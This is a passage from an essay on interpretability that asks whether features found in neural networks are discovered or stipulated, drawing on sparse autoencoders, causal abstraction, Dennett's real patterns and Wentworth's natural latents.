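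These clusters have clear effects. When Arora and colleagues switched off one labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent, and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 per cent. The boundaries between clusters are less clear. Arora and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when neurons are much closer to their own cluster than to any other. The score was 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64. Using 64 clusters gives better separation, but both scores are too low to be evidence that the neurons fall into sharply separate groups.

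A large effect could also mean only that the group contains influential features, whatever they have in common. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) controls for this by comparing the effect of changing a supernode with that of changing other features that have the same total influence but weren't selected for their concept. If the grouping matters, changing the supernode should have the more specific effect.

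### Dictionaries nested inside one another

All of these methods group units after training. Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, create several levels during training. As *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* explains, the full dictionary contains a series of smaller ones, and each has to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents. If the nested dictionaries have $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_r$ latents, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(m)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, training reduces the sum of the errors:

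$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(m_i)} \rVert_2^2$$

Suppose "dog" is one of the first 1,000 latents, which form the smallest dictionary, and "greyhound" comes later. The smallest dictionary has no "greyhound" latent, so it reconstructs texts about greyhounds better if "dog" stays active, which discourages absorption. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a separate but similar proposal, is also meant to stop broad concepts such as female names from splitting into many narrow latents, with no latent for the whole concept.

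This lets broad and narrow latents coexist, but the researcher has to choose several dictionary widths instead of one. Whether the smallest dictionary includes "greyhound" might depend on whether it has 1,000 latents or 2,000.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that a dictionary with fewer latents than there are underlying features merges parts of features that tend to occur together. For instance, if it has a latent for dogs but none for vets, the "dog" latent may point partly in the "vet" direction. The innermost dictionary of a Matryoshka autoencoder is small by design, so its broad latents might be mixtures of this kind, and therefore the wrong parents even if they had no gaps.

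*From Atoms to Trees* (2026) treats splitting as evidence that the model represents concepts in a hierarchy, and uses it to arrange latents into a "forest" of parents and children. This hypothesis is reasonable when "dog" splits into breeds, but less so for the over-splitting that Makelov and colleagues found, because placing fragments with no obvious meaning under a parent wouldn't make them more meaningful.

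### Missing parents and extra parents

If "greyhound" is a child of "dog", "dog" should be active whenever "greyhound" is. *Tree SAE* (2026) calls this condition activation coverage and argues that it is necessary but not sufficient for one latent to be the parent of another. In one example, a latent met the condition for a supposed child, but it was only weakly active on the child's texts, which had nothing to do with its usual concept. A further test, based on how the latents contribute to reconstruction, correctly identified the two as unrelated.

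Absorption casts doubt on whether parents must always meet the condition. If "greyhound" has fully absorbed "dog", the two latents are never active together, and a method based on shared activity will miss one of the closest relationships in the dictionary.

Comparing directions might find it. In the simplest case, the "greyhound" latent points along the sum of two perpendicular directions of equal length, one of which is "dog". Its cosine similarity with "dog" is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, just above the threshold used for GPT-2. But in Chanin and colleagues' spelling experiments, the "short" latent pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, so comparing directions would probably have missed that relationship too.

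Other latents have too many parents for a tree. Suppose "physics" is the parent of "optics" and "astronomy", and both of these are parents of "telescopes". The four links form a loop, but a tree with four members can have only three links. O'Neill and colleagues' procedure would have to discard one, and "telescopes" might end up under "optics" but not "astronomy". Their later rounds, which remove parents and rebuild the tree, can recover a lost link by producing overlapping families, but then a latent can have more than one place in the hierarchy.

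### Do families survive a change of dictionary?

Families would be better candidates for discovery than single latents if the same ones recurred across dictionaries. O'Neill and colleagues offer some evidence that they might. One of their astrophysics dictionaries had a family for machine learning, with members such as "Gaussian processes" and "regression analysis". For each member, they found the latent with the closest direction in the dictionary trained on machine learning papers. The astrophysics and machine learning datasets had only 330 papers in common.

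The average cosine similarity was just 0.59, but the latents had similar meanings. Replacing the labels of the astrophysics latents with those of their counterparts reduced the F1 score by only 0.06. This is one family, however. O'Neill and colleagues also matched its members individually, so their result doesn't show that the counterparts form a family in the other dictionary.

In another, less encouraging test, they matched latents in their smallest dictionary to latents in the largest, first directly and then through the middle one. If larger dictionaries simply subdivided the latents of smaller ones, both routes should lead to the same latents. Some of the resulting sets matched perfectly, mostly those with three or fewer latents, but the rest generally overlapped by between 0 and 60 per cent. Which narrow latents count as descendants of a broad one therefore depends on the dictionaries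 in between.

The number of families also seems to grow with the dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues report the typical family size and the share of latents in good families, so the number can be roughly estimated. In the smallest machine learning dictionary, 23 per cent of 3,072 latents is about 700, enough for 140 families of five. In the largest, 41 per cent of 9,216 is about 3,800, enough for 540 families of seven. For astrophysics, the estimate rises from about 180 to 320. These figures ignore overlaps between families, and the larger dictionaries also had more latents active at a time. Still, the families hardly grew, and they should have become much larger if wider dictionaries only added children to existing families.

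Patel and colleagues' supernodes look more stable. When their method considered all the features in a graph instead of the 50 most influential, the average number of features it grouped rose from 27 to 208, but the average number of supernodes rose only from 7.1 to 8.3. This is partly because they told the language model to put later features into existing groups and rarely create new ones.

A better test would be to train dictionaries of several widths on the same activations, group each dictionary's latents by the same rule, and check whether the resulting families are active on the same texts. Neither O'Neill and colleagues nor Leask and colleagues did this. If the same families appeared across many widths and a broad range of thresholds, that would be evidence against premise 2, because the researcher's settings couldn't easily explain the agreement.

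## Levels of description and whether a chosen level can be objective

Suppose feature families also vary from one dictionary to another. A researcher would then have to pick a level of detail, and premise 3 implies that whatever she finds at that level is stipulated. But people describe most complicated things at several levels, and they can be wrong at any of them. An engineer can describe a pocket calculator by its voltages or by the sums it does. If she says that it adds 2 and 2 to get 5, she is wrong, even though she could have chosen to describe its voltages instead.

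### Three kinds of level

The word "level" has several meanings. In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis: what a system computes and why, what representations and procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. One of his examples was a cash register, which adds up prices but might do so in decimal or binary, and with metal wheels or transistors. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability research to Marr's second level, since it looks for the steps between a network's inputs and its outputs.

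Levels of scale relate wholes to their parts. Williams and colleagues give the example of a neuron firing, which is one step in what a brain does. Explaining how the neuron fires means describing smaller parts, the channels that let ions through its membrane.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses "level of abstraction" differently, to mean a stated set of observables. An observable is a variable with a meaning and a list of possible values. In Floridi's wine example, a taster records colour and smell, while a buyer records the producer, vintage and price. Neither set describes smaller parts than the other, and neither is the correct one for wine.

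The granularity of features is most like a level in Floridi's sense. "Dog" and "greyhound" both belong at Marr's second level, and a greyhound isn't part of a dog in the way a cell is. The two words differ in their observables, since one records whether a text is about a dog and the other records which breed. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is almost literally a set of observables, one for each latent, and the researcher decides how many to include.

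Breeds are a finer set of observables than "dog". But two sets can differ without either being finer, as the earlier list of six colours and shapes differs from the list of nine coloured shapes.

### When a pattern is real

Daniel Dennett's paper "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a way to test whether a pattern is real without requiring a correct level of description. Dennett used one program to print several frames of 900 dots. For each frame, the program drew ten rows that alternated between ten black dots and ten white dots, which together looked like a bar code. It then added a different amount of random noise to each frame.

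On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the raw data, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A dot-by-dot record of a frame takes 900 bits. The alternative is to state the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. If noise flips each dot with probability $p$, an efficient list of exceptions takes about

$$900 \times \left[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]$$

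bits on average.

| Dots flipped | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved, before stating the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

Mentioning the bars still shortens the description of the frame at 25 per cent noise, but not at 50 per cent. At that level the frame no longer contains the pattern, even though the program started by drawing it.

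Dennett's other main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Five cells in the right arrangement form a "glider", which travels one square diagonally every four steps. No cell moves, and gliders aren't part of the rule. But someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict almost instantly that the shape will be 100 squares further along after 400 steps, if it doesn't hit anything.

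Dennett also thought that two rival patterns in the same data could both be real. Suppose Jones describes a frame with a rule that takes 50 bits to state and gets 10 per cent of the dots wrong. Brown's rule takes 250 bits and gets 4 per cent wrong. Including the exceptions, Jones's description takes about 472 bits and Brown's about 468. Both are far shorter than 900 bits, so both patterns count as real. Dennett accepted that the choice between such patterns is up to the observer, who may prefer simplicity or accuracy.

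Choosing the shortest total description does not give us a privileged level of detail, so Brown's 468 bits against Jones's 472 do not refute premise 2. Which description is shortest depends on the amount of data. With 9,000 dots and the same error rates, Jones needs about 4,270 bits and Brown about 2,430, because each rule is stated only once while the list of exceptions grows. More data favours the finer description here, as it did when biologists used BPP to count species. And a person who can tolerate a few errors doesn't need a list of exceptions at all.

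Dennett's test rules out a dictionary that memorises the data. A sparse autoencoder with one latent for every data point can have a very low training loss, but that loss doesn't include the length of the dictionary. A full description would have to include the dictionary, which in this case is as long as the data, so the memorising dictionary would not count as a pattern. But a dictionary with a "dog" latent and one with a "greyhound" latent might both pass.

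### Does the pattern depend on the observer?

A common objection is that patterns like these exist only for someone who reads them into the data. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) similarly argues that computational descriptions of the mind depend on "an external mapmaker". On this view, it is a mistake to treat such a description as part of the physical process it describes.

Dennett replied that a pattern can be there whether or not anyone notices it. Creatures with different eyes might never see the bars, but mentioning the bars would still make a description shorter. He added that people who find a real pattern can win bets with it. In an earlier essay, he imagined Martians who can predict every movement of a human body from physics alone, including each motion of a stockbroker's finger as he places an order for shares. But they would miss something if they didn't see that he could have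 placed the same order by many different motions, with the same effect on the market.

The length of a description also depends on the language, which is a version of Goodman's problem with "grue". An observer could choose a language with a single short word for one particular frame of random dots, and that frame would then have a very short description. But no language can make most random frames look orderly, because there are $2^{900}$ possible frames and fewer than $2^{801}$ descriptions of 800 bits or less. In any language, fewer than one frame in $2^{99}$ can be shortened by at least 100 bits.

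Christian List, another philosopher, has given a more general account of facts at higher levels. For him, a level consists of a language and the set of ways the world could be that the language can distinguish. Under a mapping between levels, each detailed state determines exactly one coarser state, though several detailed states may determine the same one.

A system can be deterministic at one level of description and not at another. Suppose that a machine has four detailed states, that state 1 always leads to state 3, and that state 2 always leads to state 4. Someone with a coarser language calls states 1 and 2 "ready", state 3 "red" and state 4 "green". Each detailed state determines the next one, but "ready" sometimes leads to "red" and sometimes to "green". List has used this structure to argue that a person's choices could be open even if physics is deterministic. Whether or not that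 argument works, someone who chooses the coarser language doesn't choose which colour follows "ready".

The same goes for "dog". A text about a greyhound is about a dog, whoever decided to sort texts that way. But this is a fact about the text, not the network. A pattern in a network's activations can pass Dennett's test and have a clear place in List's scheme even if later layers don't use it. Researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out whether the network uses the pattern.

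### Intervening at two levels

Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a simple description of a system is faithful to a detailed one. Both descriptions are causal models, with variables and a rule for calculating each variable from others. An intervention overrides a rule, for instance by setting a variable to a value it wouldn't otherwise have.

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the detailed model and $\mathcal{H}$ the simpler one. A function $\tau$ translates states of $\mathcal{L}$ into states of $\mathcal{H}$, and a function $\omega$ translates interventions. The simpler model is faithful if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

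$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big)=\text{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the detailed model after the intervention and "Run" gives the resulting values of all its variables. Intervening on the details and then translating has to give the same result as translating first and then intervening.

Take a circuit that adds three digits, $A$, $B$ and $C$. It first adds $A$ and $B$ and stores the sum as a tens digit $T$ and a units digit $U$. It then outputs $Y = 10T + U + C$. A simpler description has a single intermediate variable, $P = A + B$, followed by $Y = P + C$. An even simpler one has no intermediate variables and gives $Y = A + B + C$.

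To test the first description, we can run the circuit on 2, 3 and 4. It stores $T = 0$ and $U = 5$, and outputs 9. We then run it on 7, 8 and 1, which makes it store $T = 1$ and $U = 5$, and copy those two values into the first run. The output becomes 15 + 4 = 19. The simpler description predicts this, since setting $P$ to 15 when $C$ is 4 also gives 19. Its predictions always match the circuit's output, so it is faithful. The description with no intermediate variables is faithful too, although the only interventions it covers are changes to the inputs.

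Other descriptions fail:

| What the description records in the middle | Faithful? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $A + B$ | Yes | $T$ and $U$ together give $A + B$ |
| Nothing | Yes | Changing the inputs has the right effect on the total |
| Whether $A + B$ is odd or even, with digits and total recorded the same way | Yes | Odd and even numbers add predictably |
| Whether $A + B$ is below 5, with digits and total recorded the same way | No | 1 + 1 is below 5, but 4 + 4 isn't |
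| $B + C$ | No | The inputs 2, 3, 4 and 3, 2, 4 give the same $T$ and $U$ but different values of $B + C$ |

The last description would predict the right total for every input, because $A + (B + C)$ equals $(A + B) + C$, but it is false of this circuit. The two descriptions that sort numbers into two groups are about equally coarse, but only one is faithful.

Geiger and colleagues prove that any translation that groups detailed variables in this way can be built from three operations, which are ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable. Leaving out the middle of the circuit ignores variables, and combining $T$ and $U$ merges variables. Recording only odd or even merges values, as does moving from breeds to "dog".

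They connect this third operation to an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. The coarser description, "red", explains the peck better. Similarly, if a language model makes "barked" more likely for every breed of dog, "dog" explains the effect better than "greyhound" does.

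Few descriptions of a trained network will be faithful without exception, so the theory also allows approximate ones. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, a model keeps only the last digit of each of two numbers and adds those digits without dropping the ten. It is wrong by 10 for the 45 of the 100 pairs of digits that add up to 10 or more, and right for the rest, so its average error is 4.5. Whether that is close enough depends on what the description is for. Jones and Brown faced the same kind of choice.

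Geiger and colleagues also apply the theory to a network that takes two pairs of shapes and answers yes if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. A natural method is to compare the shapes within each pair and then compare the two results. They build the network by hand to work this way, with separate groups of neurons for each pair, and check that the description passes.

In networks trained on the task, no separate groups of neurons played these roles, but researchers found the two variables after rotating the space of activations. A rotation changes the axes without losing any information, as when a surveyor measures distances along and across a street instead of north and east. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation for which swapping part of the activations has the effects that the simpler description predicts.

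### If any mapping is allowed

The definition of causal abstraction also allows mappings more complicated than a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers can use any reversible mapping, they can match any algorithm to any network that solves the same task. The proof's most important assumptions are that every layer retains enough information to identify the input, and that every layer has, for each possible output, some set of activations that would produce it.

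Roughly, those two assumptions matter because they let a complicated enough mapping recover the input from the activations, calculate whatever variable the algorithm is supposed to have, and then find activations that lead to the required output. The network can then be credited with a computation that the mapping performs. This can't happen in the adding circuit, because $T$ and $U$ don't record whether the first two digits were 2 and 3 or 3 and 2. If the circuit's middle stage also kept a copy of every digit, some elaborate mapping could make $B + C$ pass.

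Sutter and colleagues then showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences about two people, like the ones in Makelov and colleagues' study, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. With a flexible enough mapping, they matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to untrained language models with random weights. They also matched it to small trained models that can't do the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to answer correctly only after about 3,000 training steps, but the match was nearly perfect from the start.

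In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this same problem, arguing that on a loose enough definition, almost any object carries out any computation. Searle's example was the wall behind him, which has so many molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the steps of a word processor. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) regard the new theorem as an even stronger argument of this kind, because it applies to a definition that includes interventions.

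One way to restrict the mappings is to allow only linear ones, such as rotations. In the 410-million-parameter model, the success of linear mappings roughly followed the model's ability to do the task, as one would hope. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings on these grounds. There is also evidence that some networks store information non-linearly, which a researcher who allows only linear mappings might miss.

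Another restriction is to require the mapping to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it did badly. The flexible mappings still worked on new sentences when the names were familiar, so new sentences alone weren't a hard enough test.

Geiger, Harding and Icard think that generalisation makes a description explanatory. They accept that a network carries out an algorithm relative to a stated class of mappings, even a very broad one, since any such mapping in principle lets researchers control the network. But they don't think every true claim of this kind explains much. If a child judges whether two pairs of shapes or faces both match or both differ by first comparing the items within each pair, she should also be able to do it with arrows that point up or down. A contrived mapping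 that fits only the original shapes and faces gives no reason to expect her to succeed with arrows.

Even linear mappings can mislead by joining two directions that the model doesn't itself connect, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features*. In one test, the first direction separated sentences about men from sentences about women, and the second made plural verbs more likely. A mapping that linked them made the model appear to use "is" after a man and "are" after a woman, although English has no such rule and the model doesn't behave that way.

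Their other example is more worrying, because a researcher might expect to find the feature. Llama 3.1 8B can add two-digit numbers, and it plausibly has a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, swapping in the value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change its answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. They could produce changes like this with a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation. But when they removed the two dimensions the mapping had found, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1 per cent.

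The model can apparently add without those dimensions, though this isn't conclusive because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The geometry also suggested this, since the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions could line up for a feature that the model does use, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A faithful description must therefore pass the intervention test, but researchers also need evidence that the model uses the variable when nobody is intervening.

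### What stating the level settles

"This network has a variable for dogs" is too vague to be true or false. A researcher can make it precise by specifying the observables (such as whether the text is about a dog), the kinds of mapping she will allow, the texts she will test, and how many errors she will accept. She might then make a claim that could easily turn out to be false, for instance that some linear direction tracks whether a text is about a dog, and that changing it has the predicted effect on at least 90 per cent of texts about pets, including texts about breeds that weren't used to find the direction.

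Several choices remain. The theory doesn't supply the observables, and *Causal Abstraction* leaves researchers to decide how to measure faithfulness in a given case. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), which studies how far one can change a representation without spoiling a simpler description of it, takes both levels as given. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that there can be more than one mapping between two levels even when both are fixed.

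These choices have different effects. Choosing to record breeds rather than dogs changes the question, but the result may still be unwelcome. Choosing to allow every mapping means that almost any answer will fit. If a researcher found a feature by allowing every mapping, a defender of premise 3 would be right to call it stipulated, because no result could have counted against it. But premise 3 is that choosing the granularity is enough to make a unit stipulated, and the adding circuit is a counterexample. An analyst can choose to describe its middle stage by $A + B$ or by whether $A + B$ is odd and be right either way, but she would be wrong to describe it by $B + C$.

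As with species, the analyst's choice affects the count. The middle stage of the circuit has two variables if she records $T$ and $U$, one if she records $A + B$, and none if she records only the inputs and the total.

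## The natural abstraction hypothesis and natural latents

According to Premise 2, no level of granularity is better than another for reasons independent of the analyst who chooses it. The main challenge to this premise is the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. If the hypothesis is true, the world is easiest to summarise at certain levels of detail, and people and neural networks tend to find the same ones.

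The hypothesis has three parts:

1. The world abstracts well. A short summary of one chunk of the world contains nearly everything about it that matters far away.
2. Different minds converge. People, AI systems and perhaps aliens all end up using roughly the same summaries.
3. Those summaries are mostly concepts that people already have, such as "tree" and "dog".

Wentworth argues that something like the first part has to be true pretty often for science to work as it does. The other two could still be false. An AI system might summarise the world efficiently in terms that no human language has words for.

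Wentworth's favourite example is a gas in a sealed, insulated container. A litre of air contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, so listing every position and velocity would take about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ numbers. But the molecules collide so often that small uncertainties soon become large ones, and after a short time only the gas's energy, volume and number of particles help to predict what it will do. Wentworth thinks that a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to use these three numbers, because the collisions destroy the rest of the information for any observer.

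The case for shared human concepts rests partly on how people learn words. A one-megabyte image file has 8 million bits, so there are $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible files, and vastly more ways of sorting them into pictures of dogs and other pictures. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal introduction to Wentworth's later work, points out that learning an arbitrary sorting would take about $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ labelled examples. People usually learn what "dog" means from one to five examples. They must therefore have only a few candidate categories in mind, and other people must have nearly the same ones, even though they have seen different dogs.

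This is good evidence that people share categories, but it doesn't show where the categories come from, because people have similar brains and also live in the same world. Psychologists have also found that people prefer a middle level of detail, called the basic level, such as "dog". An animal with different needs might prefer another level.

### All and only the shared information

Natural latents are a mathematical version of the idea. Statisticians call a variable latent if nobody observes it directly but a model uses it to explain what people do observe. This use of the word is older and broader than its use for a unit of a sparse autoencoder.

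"Natural Latents: The Concepts" begins with an example about two pictures. Alice draws some green and purple lines at random. She copies the picture, erases the purple lines from the copy and sends it to Bob, who adds his own purple lines. Carol watches Alice draw and wants to remember whatever will help her predict Bob's picture. She only needs to remember the green lines.

Other notes would contain either too little or too much:

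| What Carol writes down | Does it account for everything the pictures share? | Could she work it out from either picture alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Yes |
| The number of green lines | No | Yes |
| The position of every green line | Yes | Yes |
| The position of every line in Alice's picture | Yes | No |

The first test rules out notes that are too coarse, and the second rules out those that are too fine. Only the green lines pass both, so in this case the data favour one level of detail.

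Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define the two tests for any number of parts. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be the parts of a system and $\Lambda$ a variable that might summarise what they share. The first condition, mediation, is that the parts are independent of one another once $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(X_j \mid \Lambda)$$

The second, redundancy, is that ignoring any one part loses no information about $\Lambda$. If $X_{-j}$ stands for all the parts except $X_j$, then for every $j$,

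$$P(\Lambda \mid X_1, \dots, X_n) = P(\Lambda \mid X_{-j})$$

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. When there are only two parts, ignoring one leaves only the other, so each must contain as much information about $\Lambda$ as both together. "Natural Latents: The Concepts" uses a stricter version of redundancy, in which $\Lambda$ can be worked out from any single part.

The gas fits this pattern if we treat its detailed states at two well-separated times as its parts. Once its energy is known, the earlier state barely helps predict the later one, because of the collisions. Energy is conserved, so an observer can calculate it from either state.

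### Why two observers should agree

Natural latents are interesting mainly because of a theorem about how they relate to other people's concepts. The exact version for two parts has a short proof. Suppose that $R$ can be worked out from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone, and that $M$ is any variable that makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent. Then anyone who knows $M$ can work out $R$. For variables with a finite number of values, the argument goes like this:

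1. Fix some value $m$ of $M$. If $M = m$, then $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent.
2. Let $p$ be the probability that $R$ has the value $r$ when $M = m$. Someone who works out $R$ from $X_1$ gets $r$ with probability $p$, and so does someone who works it out from $X_2$.
3. Since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, both people get $r$ with probability $p \times p$.
4. But they always get the same answer, so the probability that both get $r$ is also $p$.
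5. Therefore $p = p^2$, which means that $p$ is 0 or 1. Given $M = m$, there is only one value that $R$ can have.

In the art project, $R$ could be the green lines. Someone might explain the resemblance between the pictures by remembering all of Alice's picture, or by using a code they invented. Either way, they must be able to recover the green lines from what they remember. If two variables both pass the strict tests, each is a function of the other, so they contain the same information.

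Real cases are seldom exact, but small failures lead only to small errors. The approximate version measures uncertainty in bits. Let $H(R \mid M)$ be the uncertainty about $R$ that remains for someone who knows $M$, and let $I(X_1; X_2 \mid M)$ be the information that the two parts still share once $M$ is known. For two parts,

$$H(R \mid M) \le H(R \mid X_1) + H(R \mid X_2) + I(X_1; X_2 \mid M)$$

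In the exact case, all three terms on the right are zero.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias, its probability of landing heads, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Alice and Bob each flip it 1,000 times, and Alice notes whether she got more heads or more tails. Someone who sees only Bob's flips can nearly always tell which she got, unless the coin is close to fair. On average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain. The other two terms are zero, because the flips are independent given the bias and Alice's own flips determine her answer. The bias must therefore determine Alice's answer to within 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's general theorem gives a looser limit of about 0.12 bits, and they leave the tighter one as an exercise.

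They use the theorem to ask when one agent can translate her concepts into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about some data and divide it into the same parts. Each has a variable that accounts for all the dependence between the parts, but the two variables may look nothing alike. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob's contains all the information about the data that hers does, provided that the data are the only connection between the two variables. So in principle, he can translate her concept into his own terms.

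Natural latents are also the only variables with this guarantee. Bob might keep a complete record of every part except one. This record passes the mediation test because, given the record, only one part remains uncertain, and it has no other uncertain part to depend on. To be sure of translating into Bob's terms, Alice therefore needs a variable that he can recover from such a record, which is what redundancy requires.

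### Different parts share different things

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed how to divide the data into parts. Applying Wentworth and Lorell's definitions to breeds of dog, an example they do not use, shows how much depends on this division.

Suppose that someone takes two photographs, each clear enough to identify the animal, and that they have nothing in common apart from what she chose to photograph:

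| How she chooses the subjects | Natural latent | Too coarse | Too fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| She picks one dog at random and photographs it twice | Which dog it is | Its breed | Its pose in the first photograph |
| She picks a breed at random and photographs two dogs of that breed | The breed | Whether it is a kind of hound | Which dog is in the first photograph |
| She picks dogs, cats or horses at random and photographs two of them | Which of the three it is | Whether it is a dog | The breed in the first photograph |

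Greyhounds might appear in all three pairs of photographs. The natural latent is an individual dog for the first pair, "greyhound" for the second and "dog" for the third. Nobody stipulates these answers, and someone who answered "greyhound" for the third pair would be wrong. But the answer depends on which pair we ask about.

The choice also matters when the parts are properties of a single animal. In the earlier example of greyhounds and corgis, we can infer an animal's breed from either its weight or its speed, and once we know the breed, neither property helps us predict the other. So the breed is the natural latent for weight and speed, and "dog" is too coarse. If we add some cats and record only whether each animal barks and whether it chases sticks, "dog" might be the natural latent and the breed might be too fine.

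"Natural Latents: The Concepts" makes the same point about gases. Within a piston that can exchange heat and gas with its surroundings, distant regions of the gas share a temperature, a pressure and a density. Two such pistons that push against each other until they balance share only a pressure, while two that touch so that heat passes between them come to share a temperature.

Some divisions have no natural latent. For example, three flips of a coin with unknown bias are independent given the bias, but one or two flips aren't enough to work it out. If the same coin is flipped 1,000 times and the flips are divided into two sets of 500, either set is large enough to give a good estimate of the bias, so the bias becomes an approximate natural latent.

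Similarly, nobody can work out the general properties of dogs from a single dog, which might have three legs. "Natural Latents: The Concepts" therefore uses large random sets of perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 dogs each. The sets share the general properties of dogs, including things most people don't know, such as the typical dog genome. But if every set contained only greyhounds, they would share the general properties of greyhounds.

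Somebody also has to know which animals are dogs before putting them into sets. The post acknowledges that this looks circular and replies that clustering can identify the dogs first. A reader commenting on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* doubts that this solves the problem, and contrasts the dog example with thermodynamics, which began with observations about heat and only later arrived at concepts such as entropy. That seems a fair criticism of the example, though the weight and speed of greyhounds and corgis show that a category can sometimes emerge without anyone sorting the animals first.

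These cases weaken premise 2, because they show that the data can favour one granularity for a given set of parts. Defenders of the premise can still say that nothing favours one set of parts over another, so the analyst still has to choose the parts.

For a language model, though, the division into parts may come from training rather than from the analyst. The model is trained to predict the rest of a text from what came before, so the obvious division is between the text so far and the text to come. In a report of a greyhound race, the breed may well affect what comes next, but in a story about someone who trips over a greyhound on the stairs, it may matter only that the animal was a dog. If so, the favoured granularity changes from text to text, while a sparse autoencoder has to use one dictionary for all of them.

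### Several levels at once

Another limitation, which matters for lists of features, is that the theorem identifies what information the parts share but not how to divide it into separate concepts. The ideal gas law lets an observer calculate any one of temperature, pressure and density from the other two, so "Natural Latents: The Concepts" treats each of the three possible pairs as an equally good natural latent. Similarly, two photographs of the same blue square share a colour and a shape. If there are three possible colours and three possible shapes, a list of the six colours and shapes records this information just as well as a list of the nine coloured shapes.

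Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of Condensation is more ambitious. *Elementary Condensation* summarises it roughly as the claim that there is a right answer to which concepts are in some data, and that agents who divide the data well enough will agree on it. The theory allows a separate variable for each subset of the parts, instead of a single variable for everything the parts share.

Three pictures each show a coloured shape. All three share a colour, which is one of four. The first two also share a shape, which is one of eight, while the third has its own shape. Each picture contains 5 bits, 2 for the colour and 3 for the shape. The theory assigns the colour to all three pictures, the shared shape to the first two, and the other shape to the third.

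*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* explains how the theory scores such an arrangement. For each subset of the pictures, add up the bits in every variable that contributes to any of them, counting only what each variable adds to the ones above it. The total can't be less than the number of bits in those pictures, and the closer it is, the better. The table compares the arrangement above with one that merges the colour and the first shape into a single 5-bit variable, which then has to contribute to all three pictures:

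| Pictures | Bits they contain | Score with colour and shape separate | Score with colour and first shape merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First and second | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Third | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| First and third | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| All three | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The merged version does just as well on all three pictures together but badly on the third alone, because describing that picture also requires looking up the shape in the other two. *Condensation and Relevance* describes this as the difference between condensing information and merely compressing it. Compression can mix everything together, whereas a good condensation lets people answer a typical question by looking at only a small part of the information.

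Condensation separates the colour from the shape if different sets of pictures share them, whereas the sparsity penalty favours the composite "blue square". If all three pictures had the same colour and the same shape, the theory would combine them into one variable.

Condensation can also produce a hierarchy. "A summary of Condensation" uses the example of 36 points on a plane, in four clusters, which form two groups. A good condensation has variables for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group, and the shape that all four clusters share. Photographs of animals might similarly have separate variables for what all greyhounds, all dogs and all animals have in common. The data would then favour certain levels, including "dog" and "greyhound", without favouring one over the other. An analyst could choose among those levels, but she couldn't add an arbitrary category such as "greyhound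 or teapot".

When two agents both have perfect scores, their concepts match in a limited way. Each variable in one agent's scheme is a function of the corresponding variable in the other's together with all the variables above it. In the example with pictures, one agent might number the shapes from 1 to 8, while another starts at a different shape for each colour. Neither can translate the other's shape number without knowing the colour. In the same way, two agents might agree completely about greyhounds and about dogs but record the difference between a greyhound and other dogs in incompatible ways. "Greyhound" would then be a better candidate for discovery than the information an agent adds to "dog" to get "greyhound".

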